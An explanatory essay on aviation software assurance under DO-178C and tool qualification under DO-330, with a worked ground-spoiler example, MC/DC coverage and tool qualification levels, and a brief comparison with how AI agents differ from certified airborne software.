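# DO-330 and aviation software assurance, and what they offer for assuring AI agents

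## How aviation approves software

Airliners depend on software to fly, navigate and brake. Before an airliner can enter service, a certification authority, the public body that approves aircraft designs, must accept its software. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Most developers of airborne software seek this acceptance by following DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which RTCA, a not-for-profit American standards body, issued in December 2011. RTCA issued DO-330 at the same time. It covers the software tools that developers use, such as code generators and test checkers, and sets out what a project must show before it may rely on a tool for work that engineers would otherwise do or check.

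Authorities certify airplanes, engines and propellers, as Boeing engineer Elliott (2011) points out in the slides *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. They approve software only as part of an onboard system. So the process starts with the question of what would happen to the aircraft if a system went wrong, not with the code.

### Grading failures

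Engineers list each system's functions and work out how the aircraft would be affected if each function were lost or malfunctioned. They place each "failure condition" in one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance for large airplanes, defines the classes and pairs each with a probability. The right-hand column below gives the software level normally assigned to each class.

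| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
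| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | none | E |

This grading doesn't require understanding the code. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground. The software may be very complex, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter: it can give false alerts, mislead the crew, or stop predicting.

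US and European rules require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. When engineers calculate the probability, the FAA interprets the phrase as one in a billion or less per flight hour, but tolerates a result up to about three times higher because component failure data are rough. For example, a thousand airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, a given catastrophic condition has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time.

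The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system-caused accidents of this kind combined. Checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since.

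Given its origin, the one-in-a-billion threshold is a convention, and the FAA treats it as one. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

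Hydraulic pumps wear out, and their maker can run many of them, count the failures and publish a rate. An analyst can then multiply the rates of two independent pumps to show that both will almost never fail on the same flight. Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not wear, and every copy contains those mistakes from the first day. Adding a second computer that runs the same program gives no protection, since both will fail in the same way on the same inputs. The FAA's definition accordingly counts failures as one unless they can be shown to be independent.

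The industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a NASA guide with co-authors from Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the FAA, also says that the statistical quality methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. No practical amount of testing would demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but for complex ones, developers either cannot list all the states or would have too many tests to run.

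The substitute is "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The amount of work depends on the harm an error could do. According to LDRA, another tool vendor, engineers derive a system's assurance level from the severity of the failure conditions it could contribute to, then pass that level down to its hardware and software. The level assigned to software is called the software level and ranges from A to E.

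A software level therefore indicates how hard people looked for mistakes. It is not a failure rate, and under DO-178C, safety analysts may not use it as one. When an authority accepts level A software in a system whose failure would be catastrophic, it relies on an engineering judgement that this much scrutiny is enough. The one-in-a-billion figure is not part of the evidence for the code.

### Four versions of DO-178

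Digital avionics arrived before anyone had agreed how to approve them. An RTCA committee began work in May 1980 with a working group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and DO-178 appeared in January 1982. Elliott describes it as a collection of best practices. It gave applicants and authorities a common language and three grades of software (critical, essential and non-essential), but it set no specific objectives, and applicants had only to meet its intent. Rapita Systems instead describes it as a prescriptive set of processes and dates the grading by criticality to the 1985 revision. Elliott is right at least about the grades, because the FAA's table for reusing old software lists the same three categories for the 1982 text.

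Users soon agreed that the original DO-178 needed revising. It did not discuss the software process, and companies could not tell which documents an authority would want to see. DO-178A (1985) set rigorous requirements for process and documentation, and used levels numbered 1 to 3. According to Elliott, companies new to avionics did not know how to satisfy DO-178A, whole projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and authorities in different regions interpreted the same text differently.

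RTCA published DO-178B, a complete rewrite of the standard, in December 1992, after work that began in 1989. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, lists two of its lasting changes. The first was more software levels, now A to E and tied to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. The second was tables of the objectives required at each level. An objective is a result the developer must show, such as "source code conforms to standards", and the developer proposes the activities to achieve it. DO-178B also focused testing on the requirements, whereas DO-178A had called for tests of the code's structure without defining them.

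By 2004 teams were generating code from graphical models, writing in object-oriented languages and proving properties of programs mathematically, and DO-178B did not deal adequately with any of these techniques. The committee that met from 2005 to 2011 nevertheless had instructions to preserve the 1992 approach. It saw no reason to make approval harder, and Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes its aim as improvement "without raising the bar". Much of DO-178C repairs the old text. For example, DO-178B asked developers to ensure that breaches of partitioning, the separation that keeps one program from corrupting another, were "prevented or isolated", whereas DO-178C accepts only prevention. The committee kept the core document neutral about technology and covered the new techniques in separate volumes. Elliott, who followed the object-oriented group, reports that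 it made little progress for two years and then needed new people and a new direction.

Six companion documents came out of the same effort:

- DO-330 sets objectives for qualifying software tools, and RTCA made it self-contained so that other industries could use it too.
- DO-331 covers development in which models serve as the basis for the software.
- DO-332 covers object-oriented programming and related techniques.
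- DO-333 covers formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to verify software.
- DO-278A applies much the same approach to ground systems such as those for air traffic management.
- DO-248C explains the others, with 84 answers to frequent questions, 21 discussion papers and a rationale for the objectives.

EUROCAE publishes the same texts under its own numbers, so that a European engineer who cites ED-12C means DO-178C, and ED-215 is DO-330.

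### A recognized route, not a law

The legal requirements are in the airworthiness regulations, not in these documents. For large airplanes, the regulations require, among other things, that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. Authorities publish guidance on how an applicant can show compliance. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable means, "but not the only means". A company may propose another, but if it chooses the circular, it must follow it in all applicable respects.

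EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires an alternative to DO-178C to meet the underlying requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and win EASA's approval for the particular product. Equivalence is hard to show because no one can measure the safety that DO-178C delivers. An applicant with a different method has no number to match and must persuade the authority by argument. Following the standard is far more predictable, since the authority has already agreed what counts as compliance. "Certification credit" is the industry's term for the authority's acceptance that an activity, or a tool's output, satisfies an objective.

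The guidance also lets a company use its existing processes for the older DO-178B standard on new software if those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software of at least the same level, and have not changed significantly. A company that does this may not claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

### One requirement, from plan to summary

Suppose an airliner's ground spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after touchdown, should extend only if the pilot has armed them and at least one of the two main landing gear legs is carrying weight. (The example is invented, and its logic is simpler than a real aircraft's.) Spoilers that opened at the wrong moment could cause a crash, so the safety assessment assigns level A to the software that controls them.

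The developer first writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which describes the software, its level, the methods and tools the team will use, and how the planned activities will satisfy each objective. The authority or its delegate sees the plan early, while disagreements are still easy to resolve.

Engineers next write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do as seen from outside, such as extending the spoilers within a set number of milliseconds of receiving certain inputs. From these they develop an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A low-level requirement might name the variable that holds the state of the left leg and specify what the function does when the sensor signal is invalid. The design also produces requirements that nobody asked for at the start,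 such as a rule to ignore any signal shorter than 20 milliseconds because the sensor flickers on rough runways. DO-178C calls these "derived requirements" and requires that they go back to the safety engineers, who must check that they have not created a hazard.

The programmer then writes the code, which here comes down to a single decision: armed and (left or right).

Verification accompanies every step. Reviewers check the high-level requirements against the system's requirements, the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and the code against the low-level ones. Testers derive both the tests and the expected results from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs. They must not derive tests from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the reason from RTCA's clarifications: a tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it does as the expected result, and will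 never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

Documented links connect all this material, a property called traceability. A reviewer can follow them from the spoiler requirement to the line of code and the tests, which reveals any required function that nobody implemented. The reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. This reveals code that nobody asked for, which matters because an unrequested function in an aircraft is itself a hazard.

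For the more critical objectives, the standard also requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must verify it. Configuration management tracks which versions of documents and files belong together, and quality assurance staff check that the team followed its plans. At the end, the developer writes a Software Accomplishment Summary, which reports how the finished work compares with the plan and which known problems remain open. The authority bases its decision largely on this summary and can ask for any of the records behind it.

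By the usual count, DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. The largest step is from D to C. At level D the developer has to show that the software meets its high-level requirements, but the authority takes little interest in its internal design. From level C upward, low-level requirements, code and structure are also examined. Level A adds only two objectives to level B. One concerns machine code that a compiler inserts and that nobody can trace to the source, and the other is the coverage measure described below. Level A also requires independence for many more of the objectives, which widens the practical gap between A and B.

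All of this work takes the spoiler requirement as given. Holloway and Graydon conclude that the reasoning behind DO-178C depends on a separate safety process and the requirements it produces. If the safe rule was to wait for weight on both legs, and the system engineers wrote "at least one", the software team could satisfy all 71 objectives and still produce software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement. The standard's stated purpose is software that performs its "intended function", and others decide what that function should be.

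### Modified condition/decision coverage

Tests written from requirements can leave some code unexecuted, perhaps because a test is missing or because the code does something no requirement mentions. So developers measure how much of the code their tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that this coverage is a measure of testing, not a way of testing. When coverage reveals a gap, the team looks for the cause, and any test they add must also be written from a requirement.

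The demands rise with the software level. Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. This is a weak requirement because the tests can run every statement and still miss an "or" where the programmer needed an "and". Level B adds decision coverage, in which each decision (a whole true-or-false expression) comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which also examines the conditions, the simple true-or-false inputs that make up a decision. Under MC/DC, every condition must take both values, every decision must take both outcomes, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

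The spoiler decision is "A and (B or C)", where A means the spoilers are armed, B means there is weight on the left leg, and C means there is weight on the right leg. Three conditions allow eight combinations of true (T) and false (F). Decision coverage needs only two of them, such as TTF, which makes the decision true, and FTF, which makes it false. But a program that checked only A would pass both tests. MC/DC needs four combinations: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT.

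| Condition | Pair that isolates it | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A (armed) | TTF and FTF | true, false |
| B (left leg) | TTF and TFF | true, false |
| C (right leg) | TFT and TFF | true, false |

Within each pair only one letter changes and the outcome changes with it, so that condition must be the cause.

A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2ⁿ to test every combination. The saving is trivial with three conditions. With 36, MC/DC might need only 37 tests, while testing every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems. About four in five contained a single condition, but two expressions contained 36 or more. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller,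 1994), by engineers at Boeing and at Rockwell's Collins avionics business, presented the measure to journal readers about two years after DO-178B had made it an objective.

Full MC/DC can still miss a mistake. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests give the same answers as before and still achieve MC/DC. But the aircraft would now extend its spoilers whenever the right leg carried weight, even when they were not armed, and the right leg carries weight at the start of every takeoff. A test with the spoilers not armed and both legs on the ground would catch the error. A tester who reads the requirement with any care would write that test, but MC/DC does not call for it. Coverage can expose careless testing, but finding errors still depends on the requirements and on the people who write tests from them.

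Elliott reports a different complaint about MC/DC, that it is a method listed as an objective. DO-178C is supposed to specify results and leave the means open. Because it names MC/DC for level A, a developer with a better idea has no alternative within the standard.

### What an AI agent is, and how it differs

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that works on a task over many steps by using software tools or acting on other systems. For example, an agent given a fault report for a program may read the program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again until the tests pass.

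The spoiler software has one intended function, which its developers wrote down before they wrote any code. A general-purpose agent takes on whatever task a user describes in ordinary language, so engineers cannot draw up the finite list of functions that a safety assessment starts from. Programmers write the code that runs the agent's model, but the agent's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical values that training sets. No low-level requirement specifies any one of those values, so a reviewer cannot trace them back to requirements. A test of the spoiler logic has one right answer, which a correct program gives every time, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it goes and may choose differently the next time it receives the same request. The agent also takes in web pages and files that strangers wrote, and it can act on systems that its developer has never seen.

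When a company modifies approved airborne software, the FAA expects it to analyse what the modification affects and redo verification accordingly. Traceability limits how much work this takes. Retraining a model, by contrast, changes values throughout it at once, and the developer has no similar traceability to show which behaviours stayed the same.

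## What DO-330 requires of a software tool

The team that builds the spoiler software would use a compiler to turn the source code into machine code. It might use a second program to check the code against the company's coding rules, and a third to record which conditions the tests had exercised. Any of these programs can contain mistakes. DO-178C determines which of them the team must qualify under DO-330.

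### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a team can trust a tool for one stated use on one project. A tool needs it if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Both conditions must hold, and the second exempts a good many tools. Most projects do not qualify their compiler, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), because they test the compiled program, and those tests check the compiler's work too. (The Forum is a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group that publishes clarifications of their software standards. Its papers have no official force.)

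Reading the output of a tool that only looks for errors is not enough to verify it. If the program that checks coding rules reports no violations, an engineer who reads the report and finds nothing odd has verified very little, because the program may have missed a violation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software grants the exemption only if the independent check also confirms the activity that the tool was meant to replace. In practice, someone would have to compare the code with the rules again, so the tool would save no work.

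The FAA turned the test into three conditions, which *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) reproduces from an FAA order. A tool needs qualification only if it could insert an error or miss one, its output will not be verified, and it meets or replaces an objective.

For example, developers often run tests on a simulator of the aircraft's computer. In *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to DO-330, Pothon (2013) explains that the simulator needs qualification only if those tests count as evidence that the program is compatible with the real computer. In that case, the team must show that the simulator and the computer are equivalent for those tests, which it can do by running a representative set on both and comparing the results.

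LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's aim that a tool provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. Human code reviewers also miss things, so a tool need not be perfect. The comparison is qualitative, and DO-330 calls for evidence of how people built and checked the tool, not for an error rate.

DO-178B also accepted only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Kornecki notes that this definition covers only the output, not how the tool produces it. DO-330 retains a provision on determinism, which poses a problem for language models because their output is usually partly random.

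### Why the committee wrote a separate document

Tool qualification first appeared in DO-178B in 1992. The guidance ran to less than four pages, according to *DO-330 Introduction* by the consultancy AFuzion, and it recognized two kinds of tool. A "development tool" produced output that became part of the airborne software, so it could introduce errors, and it had to satisfy the same objectives as the airborne software itself. A "verification tool" could not introduce an error but might fail to detect one, and it needed only evidence that it did what its user required under normal conditions.

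DO-178B classified tools as development or verification tools by what they did, regardless of how a team used their results. A team could qualify a tool under the less demanding requirements for verification tools and then cite its findings as a reason to skip other checks. DO-178C replaced these categories. It classifies a tool by the harm its errors could do and, if the tool only looks for errors, by how much certification credit the team claims for its result.

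DO-178B was also unclear about tool requirements. Pothon shows that one of its paragraphs treated the tool operational requirements as equivalent to software requirements, while another gave them the role of system requirements. A company therefore could not tell whether it had to produce one layer of documents or two.

The committee could have fixed these problems in a supplement to DO-178C, as it did for models and formal methods. Pothon explains why it did not. Automated tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, and the committee wanted to encourage their use. That argument also applies outside aviation. If several industries accepted the same qualification process, a vendor could follow it once for a tool it sold to all of them, and buyers would have more and better tools to choose from.

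DO-330 therefore does not specify which tools need qualifying or how strictly. An industry adopting it must state that DO-330 applies, define its own criteria, and use them to assign each tool one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-330 supplies the objectives for each level. An appendix reproduces the criteria from DO-278A, the standard for ground systems, as a model for others to adapt. LDRA lists two more aviation standards that use DO-330, one for airborne electronic hardware and one for aeronautical data such as navigation databases. All of these uses are within aviation, and Pothon expected DO-330 to be used first, and probably most, for airborne software. The text reflects this because the committee adapted it from DO-178.

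### Three criteria and five levels

For airborne software, the criteria are in section 12.2 of DO-178C. The tool's qualification level depends on which criterion it meets and on the level of the software the team is building.

| Criterion | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
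| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and the team claims credit only for the activity that the tool performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The main example for criterion 1 is a code generator, a program that translates a graphical model into source code. If the software is level A and nobody reviews the generated code against the model, the generator needs TQL-1 and must satisfy 76 objectives, compared with 14 for a tool at TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that most tools that need qualification are at TQL-5. It wrote its paper because drone developers had complained that tool qualification restrained innovation.

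Whether criterion 2 or criterion 3 applies depends on what the team claims, so the same tool can fall under either. In an invented example, some level A braking software divides by wheel speed. The team checks it with a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, to find any division where the divisor could be zero. The analyser replaces the part of the code review that would look for such faults, and the team claims credit for nothing else. Criterion 3 applies, and the analyser needs TQL-5. If it misses a dangerous division, the team still has to run tests with abnormal inputs, including a wheel speed of zero, and one of them will probably expose the fault.

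Then someone proposes to drop those tests, on the ground that the analyser has already shown that no division can fail. The analyser and the code it examines are unchanged, but the tests can no longer catch a fault that it overlooks. Criterion 2 therefore applies, and the analyser needs TQL-4. Pothon explains the stricter level by one of the main principles of DO-178C, which is to pass software through several filters so that one can catch what another misses. Dropping the tests removes a filter and makes the team depend more on the tool. On level C or D software, the analyser would need only TQL-5.

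The committee did not intend TQL-4 to keep such tools out of use. A team that cannot obtain the evidence for TQL-4 can qualify the analyser at TQL-5 and keep running the tests. If the analyser is a commercial product, the team may also assemble the missing evidence itself. The team can also ask the authority for a lower level than the table gives, on the grounds that the credit is minor or that other activities would probably detect the same errors. DO-178B allowed this in a note that companies found hard to apply, and Pothon was not sure in 2013 that the new explanation would work any better.

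### The user's requirements and the developer's

Tool qualification involves two parties. The tool user is the team that applies the tool on its project, and the tool developer is whoever built it. They can belong to the same company or different ones.

The user starts with the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the first document that the authority sees. In it, the user states that the tool needs qualification, gives the level and explains what credit the project will claim. The user then writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do on this project and in what environment. The developer derives more detailed "tool requirements" from these, then a design and code. The developer reviews each, builds the executable program and tests it. The user installs the delivered tool on the project's own computers, checks it again there, and presents the combined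 evidence to the authority.

The operational requirements need to cover only the functions the user wants, while the tool requirements must describe every function and feature of the tool, including those that no user on the project asked for. DO-330 treats these extras as derived requirements, and somebody must check that they do not interfere with the functions and outputs the user relies on. For example, an analyser might have an option to suppress repeated warnings. Even if the operational requirements never mentioned this option, the user would want to know that it cannot hide a real fault.

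Airborne software runs on a target computer in the aircraft. The equivalent for a tool is the "tool operational environment", the workstation and surrounding software that the project uses. The developer has usually tested the tool on other machines, and DO-330 strongly recommends that those machines resemble the user's.

DO-330 also adapts the rules on abnormal conditions. The tool requirements should identify how the tool can fail and define how it responds, and the developer writes tests from them. According to Pothon, the purpose is to prevent wrong outputs. This is a sensible priority for a tool, since a crash delays work, whereas a wrong result that looks right may reach the aircraft.

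Tools also depend on code their developers did not write, such as the operating system's routines for reading files and allocating memory. Kornecki had pointed out that DO-178B left it unclear whether a tool's machine code included the workstation's operating system. DO-330 calls such routines "external components". At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers must check that the developer has identified them and their interfaces correctly. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise each external function the tool uses.

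### Eleven tables of objectives

DO-330 lists its objectives in eleven tables, one more than DO-178C, because the committee added table T-0 for the tool user's work. The right-hand column below shows how the work is usually divided when the tool is a commercial product.

| Table | Subject | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| T-0 | Use of the tool on the project | Mostly the user |
| T-1 | Planning | Mostly both, each for their own part |
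| T-2 | Development of the tool | Developer |
| T-3 to T-5 | Review of the tool's requirements, design and code | Developer |
| T-6 | Testing of the tool | Developer |
| T-7 | Checks that the tests were adequate | Developer |
| T-8 | Configuration management | Both |
| T-9 | Quality assurance | Both |
| T-10 | Liaison with the certification authority | User |

T-0 has seven objectives. The analyser for the braking software can illustrate them, assuming the team has dropped the tests and needs TQL-4.

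1. The team establishes the need for qualification. It records that the analyser will replace part of the code review and certain tests, and that nobody will repeat either.
2. The team defines the tool operational requirements. These list the faults that the analyser must find, the programming language it must read, the computer it will run on and the form of its reports.
3. The team installs the executable program in the operational environment.
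4. The operational requirements are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. A requirement to report "all serious faults" would fail, because no one could write a test for it until somebody defined "serious". The text that describes the activity for this objective omits the word "verifiable", but the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) advises teams to check for it anyway.
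5. The installed tool's functions and outputs comply with the operational requirements. The team might run the analyser on code samples that contain known faults and on others that contain none. At TQL-1 and TQL-2 this objective calls for independence. The Forum interprets this, in *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), to mean that the people who write these cases should not be the people who developed the tool.
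6. The operational requirements are sufficient and correct for the process that the tool replaces. Reviewers compare them with the plan that the authority saw, as the Forum sets out in *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018). Suppose the discarded tests would also have exposed overflow, in which a number grows too large for its variable, and the operational requirements mention only division by zero. The analyser could pass objective 5 without a mistake, and nobody would be looking for overflow.
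7. The tool meets the needs of the project when it runs in the operational environment. The team tries it on representative material from the real project and may find, for example, that the analyser skips any function written in assembly language. This objective covers needs that nobody wrote down.

Objectives 6 and 7 cover validation, which means checking that the requirements are the right ones. DO-178C leaves validation to the system engineers, but a tool has no system engineers above it. DO-330 therefore assigns validation to the tool's user, because only the user knows which activity the project intends the tool to replace. In this respect, DO-330 requires more of tools than DO-178C requires of airborne software.

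### What TQL-4 adds to TQL-5

A team can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any evidence from its developer. Most of the 14 objectives are in table T-0, and the rest cover configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority. The user can meet them all alone by writing down what the tool must do, installing it, running it on suitable cases and keeping records. The Forum for Aeronautical Software calls this a "full black box approach". The committee wanted TQL-5 to be no harder to meet than the old requirements for verification tools, and Pothon says that TQL-5 clarifies the content of the work without requiring more activities or data.

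TQL-4 calls for tool requirements that describe every function, some detail about the tool's architecture, and evidence that the tool complies with those requirements. Normally only the developer has this material, so a vendor that declines to share it can prevent its customers from reaching TQL-4. The planning objectives in table T-1 also begin to apply at this level.

The reason for accepting less at TQL-5 is clearest for criterion 3 tools. They cannot put an error into the aircraft, and every other check that DO-178C requires is still in place. A black-box test with a few hundred samples might well miss a rare blind spot in the tool, but an error missed because of that blind spot would still have to escape the remaining reviews and tests to reach the aircraft. The argument is weaker for criterion 2 tools at software levels C and D, where the team may drop other activities and still stay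 at TQL-5. The justification there is that the software could do less harm.

DO-330 added an objective that applies at every level: the user must analyse whether the tool's known problems affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this "may appear somewhat difficult" when the vendor supplies no data. The committee kept the objective because a known limitation might reduce the credit that a project can claim.

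### Commercial tools

Having the user write operational requirements before the developer builds the tool works for tools made in-house, but a commercial vendor finishes its product before it knows who most of its customers will be. Under DO-178B, this mismatch was a serious obstacle for development tools. Kornecki observed that the part of a modern tool that performs the translation is usually hidden inside it, that vendors treat the method as a trade secret, and that efforts to qualify such a tool were "most likely doomed" unless the vendor disclosed the tool's design.

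Section 11.3 of DO-330 divides the operational requirements in two. The vendor writes down what it expects its customers to need as "developer tool operational requirements", then builds and verifies the tool against them. Each customer later assesses this document and adds to it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1004 Clarification of developer-TOR* (2018) explains that the additions consist of any extra requirements and a description of the inputs the tool will receive on the project, rather than a further layer of requirements. The customer may write them long after the vendor has finished. The vendor's document serves T-0 objectives 4 and 5, and the version completed by the customer serves objectives 6 and 7.

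The vendor's qualification plan also has to state what remains for customers to do. According to the Forum's *FTP1016 DO-330/ED-215 Developer* (2018), it would typically list the objectives that the vendor has not satisfied and any tests that the vendor could not perform because its machines did not represent the customer's. DO-330's table for users, however, assigns them all the quality assurance objectives, including assurance that the work followed approved development standards. The Forum's *FTP1007* (2020), a paper on how vendor and customer share this work, identifies the assignment as an error, since the vendor works to those standards.

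Many vendors sell "qualification packages" that contain their share of the evidence. A customer who buys one must still establish that it suits the environment in which the project will use the tool.

Commercial tools also tend to have many functions, and a project may want to qualify only some of them, or qualify them at different levels. DO-330 allows this if a protection mechanism prevents the less trusted functions from affecting the outputs of the others. For example, the developer might run the functions in separate areas of memory or disable the unwanted ones. These provisions do not apply to a tool whose functions are all at TQL-5.

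### Reuse after a change

A previously qualified tool needs little extra work for a new use if that use requires the same TQL or a lower one and the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are unchanged.

Workstations and operating systems often change during a long aircraft project. If only the environment changes, the user has to show that the machines on which the developer tested the tool still represent the ones in use, and then review the checks made in the operational environment. Pothon considers this probably the most important of the reuse provisions, because the user can do the whole analysis without the developer. A change to the tool itself requires an analysis of what the change affects and new verification of those parts. Bhagat and Jingar (2013), in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*, studied this kind of analysis for test equipment that a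 company had built in-house and qualified under DO-178B.

### Service history

DO-330 and DO-178C have equivalent rules on service history, the record of how a product has performed in use. Pothon thinks it may still be very difficult to claim credit for service history with airborne software, but he sees a better prospect for tools. A team that wants criterion 2 credit can begin with criterion 3. It qualifies the analyser at TQL-5, keeps running the tests it would like to drop, and records the results. If the tests never find an error, the team can propose to drop them and present the record and the TQL-5 evidence as its case for TQL-4.

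This procedure is useful because, while the tests continue, each one checks the analyser. The team therefore collects evidence about what the tool misses, not just a count of the hours it has run. The weakness is that careful programmers may have written code with no faulty divisions, in which case the tests would find nothing however poor the analyser was.

### Tools that help to qualify tools

A developer working toward TQL-1 has a lot of reviewing and testing to do, and will want to automate some of it with a second tool, which may also need qualification. DO-178B required this because a development tool had to satisfy the same objectives as airborne software. Those objectives included the guidance on tools, so the guidance also applied to any tool that helped build the development tool.

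DO-330 replaces this with a rule that keeps the chain of qualified tools short. A second tool that could insert an error into the first needs the same TQL as the first, while one that could only miss an error in the first needs TQL-5. Criterion 2 does not apply. As with airborne software, a tool whose output somebody verifies is exempt. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) confirms that the chain stops at TQL-5, so the tools behind a TQL-5 tool do not need qualification. This fits the black-box treatment, because if the authority does not ask how the developer built a tool, it has no reason to ask which other tools the developer used.

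DO-330 also lists the use of dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative to qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. In *DO 330 case studies RC*, NASA describes a project that studied whether a team could qualify a proof checker instead of the verification tool that produces the proofs.

### Approval for one project only

No one can buy a tool that is already qualified, however much evidence the vendor assembles, because DO-178C defines tool qualification as the process necessary to obtain certification credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns against confusing this meaning with the one in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, where qualification describes a level of quality the tool itself must have.

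Authorities approve software only as part of an onboard system, and the restriction applies the same rule to tools. The restriction also follows from the criteria, which use project details that a vendor cannot know in advance. A tool's level depends on the software's level and on which activities the team gives up, and two of the seven T-0 objectives compare the tool with the project's needs.

Companies dislike the rule because they want to pay for qualification only once. Kornecki wrote in 2007 that there might be a business case for qualifying development tools if one qualification could serve many projects, but that mixing tool evidence with project evidence made reuse much less feasible. DO-330 keeps the rule but addresses part of the complaint. It divides the work between the tool's user and its developer, so a company can present the same project-independent evidence each time and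 produce new evidence only for the user's share.

### Moving from DO-178B

Many companies had already qualified tools under DO-178B and did not want to start over. FAA guidance, which recognizes DO-330 as an acceptable method, maps the old tool categories to the new levels. A development tool corresponds to TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C, and TQL-4 for level D. A verification tool corresponds to TQL-5, or to TQL-4 if a project wants to claim criterion 2 credit for it on level A or B software.

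The new criteria change little for most tools. Where TQL-5 is enough, a company that updates software approved under DO-178B may keep its old qualification process, even for later changes to the tool. It may also keep the old process for a development tool if the original level was high enough. Where a former verification tool now needs TQL-4, the company must qualify it again under DO-330. This is the only case where the new criteria clearly add work to an existing practice, and it affects teams that had used a lightly examined tool to justify doing less checking.

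A company can declare that its updated software satisfies DO-178C even if some of its tools were qualified under DO-178B and have not changed since, but it cannot claim that those tools satisfy DO-330. Pothon reports that DO-330's appendix strongly recommends comparing the old qualifications with the new objectives anyway, because companies probably misread parts of the earlier guidance.

### Inconsistencies in the TQL-5 text

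DO-330 has also needed a lot of explanation. Eight of the first ten papers on RTCA's public list of Forum clarifications are about it. Several deal with TQL-5, the level most tools need, where DO-330 is inconsistent about paperwork.

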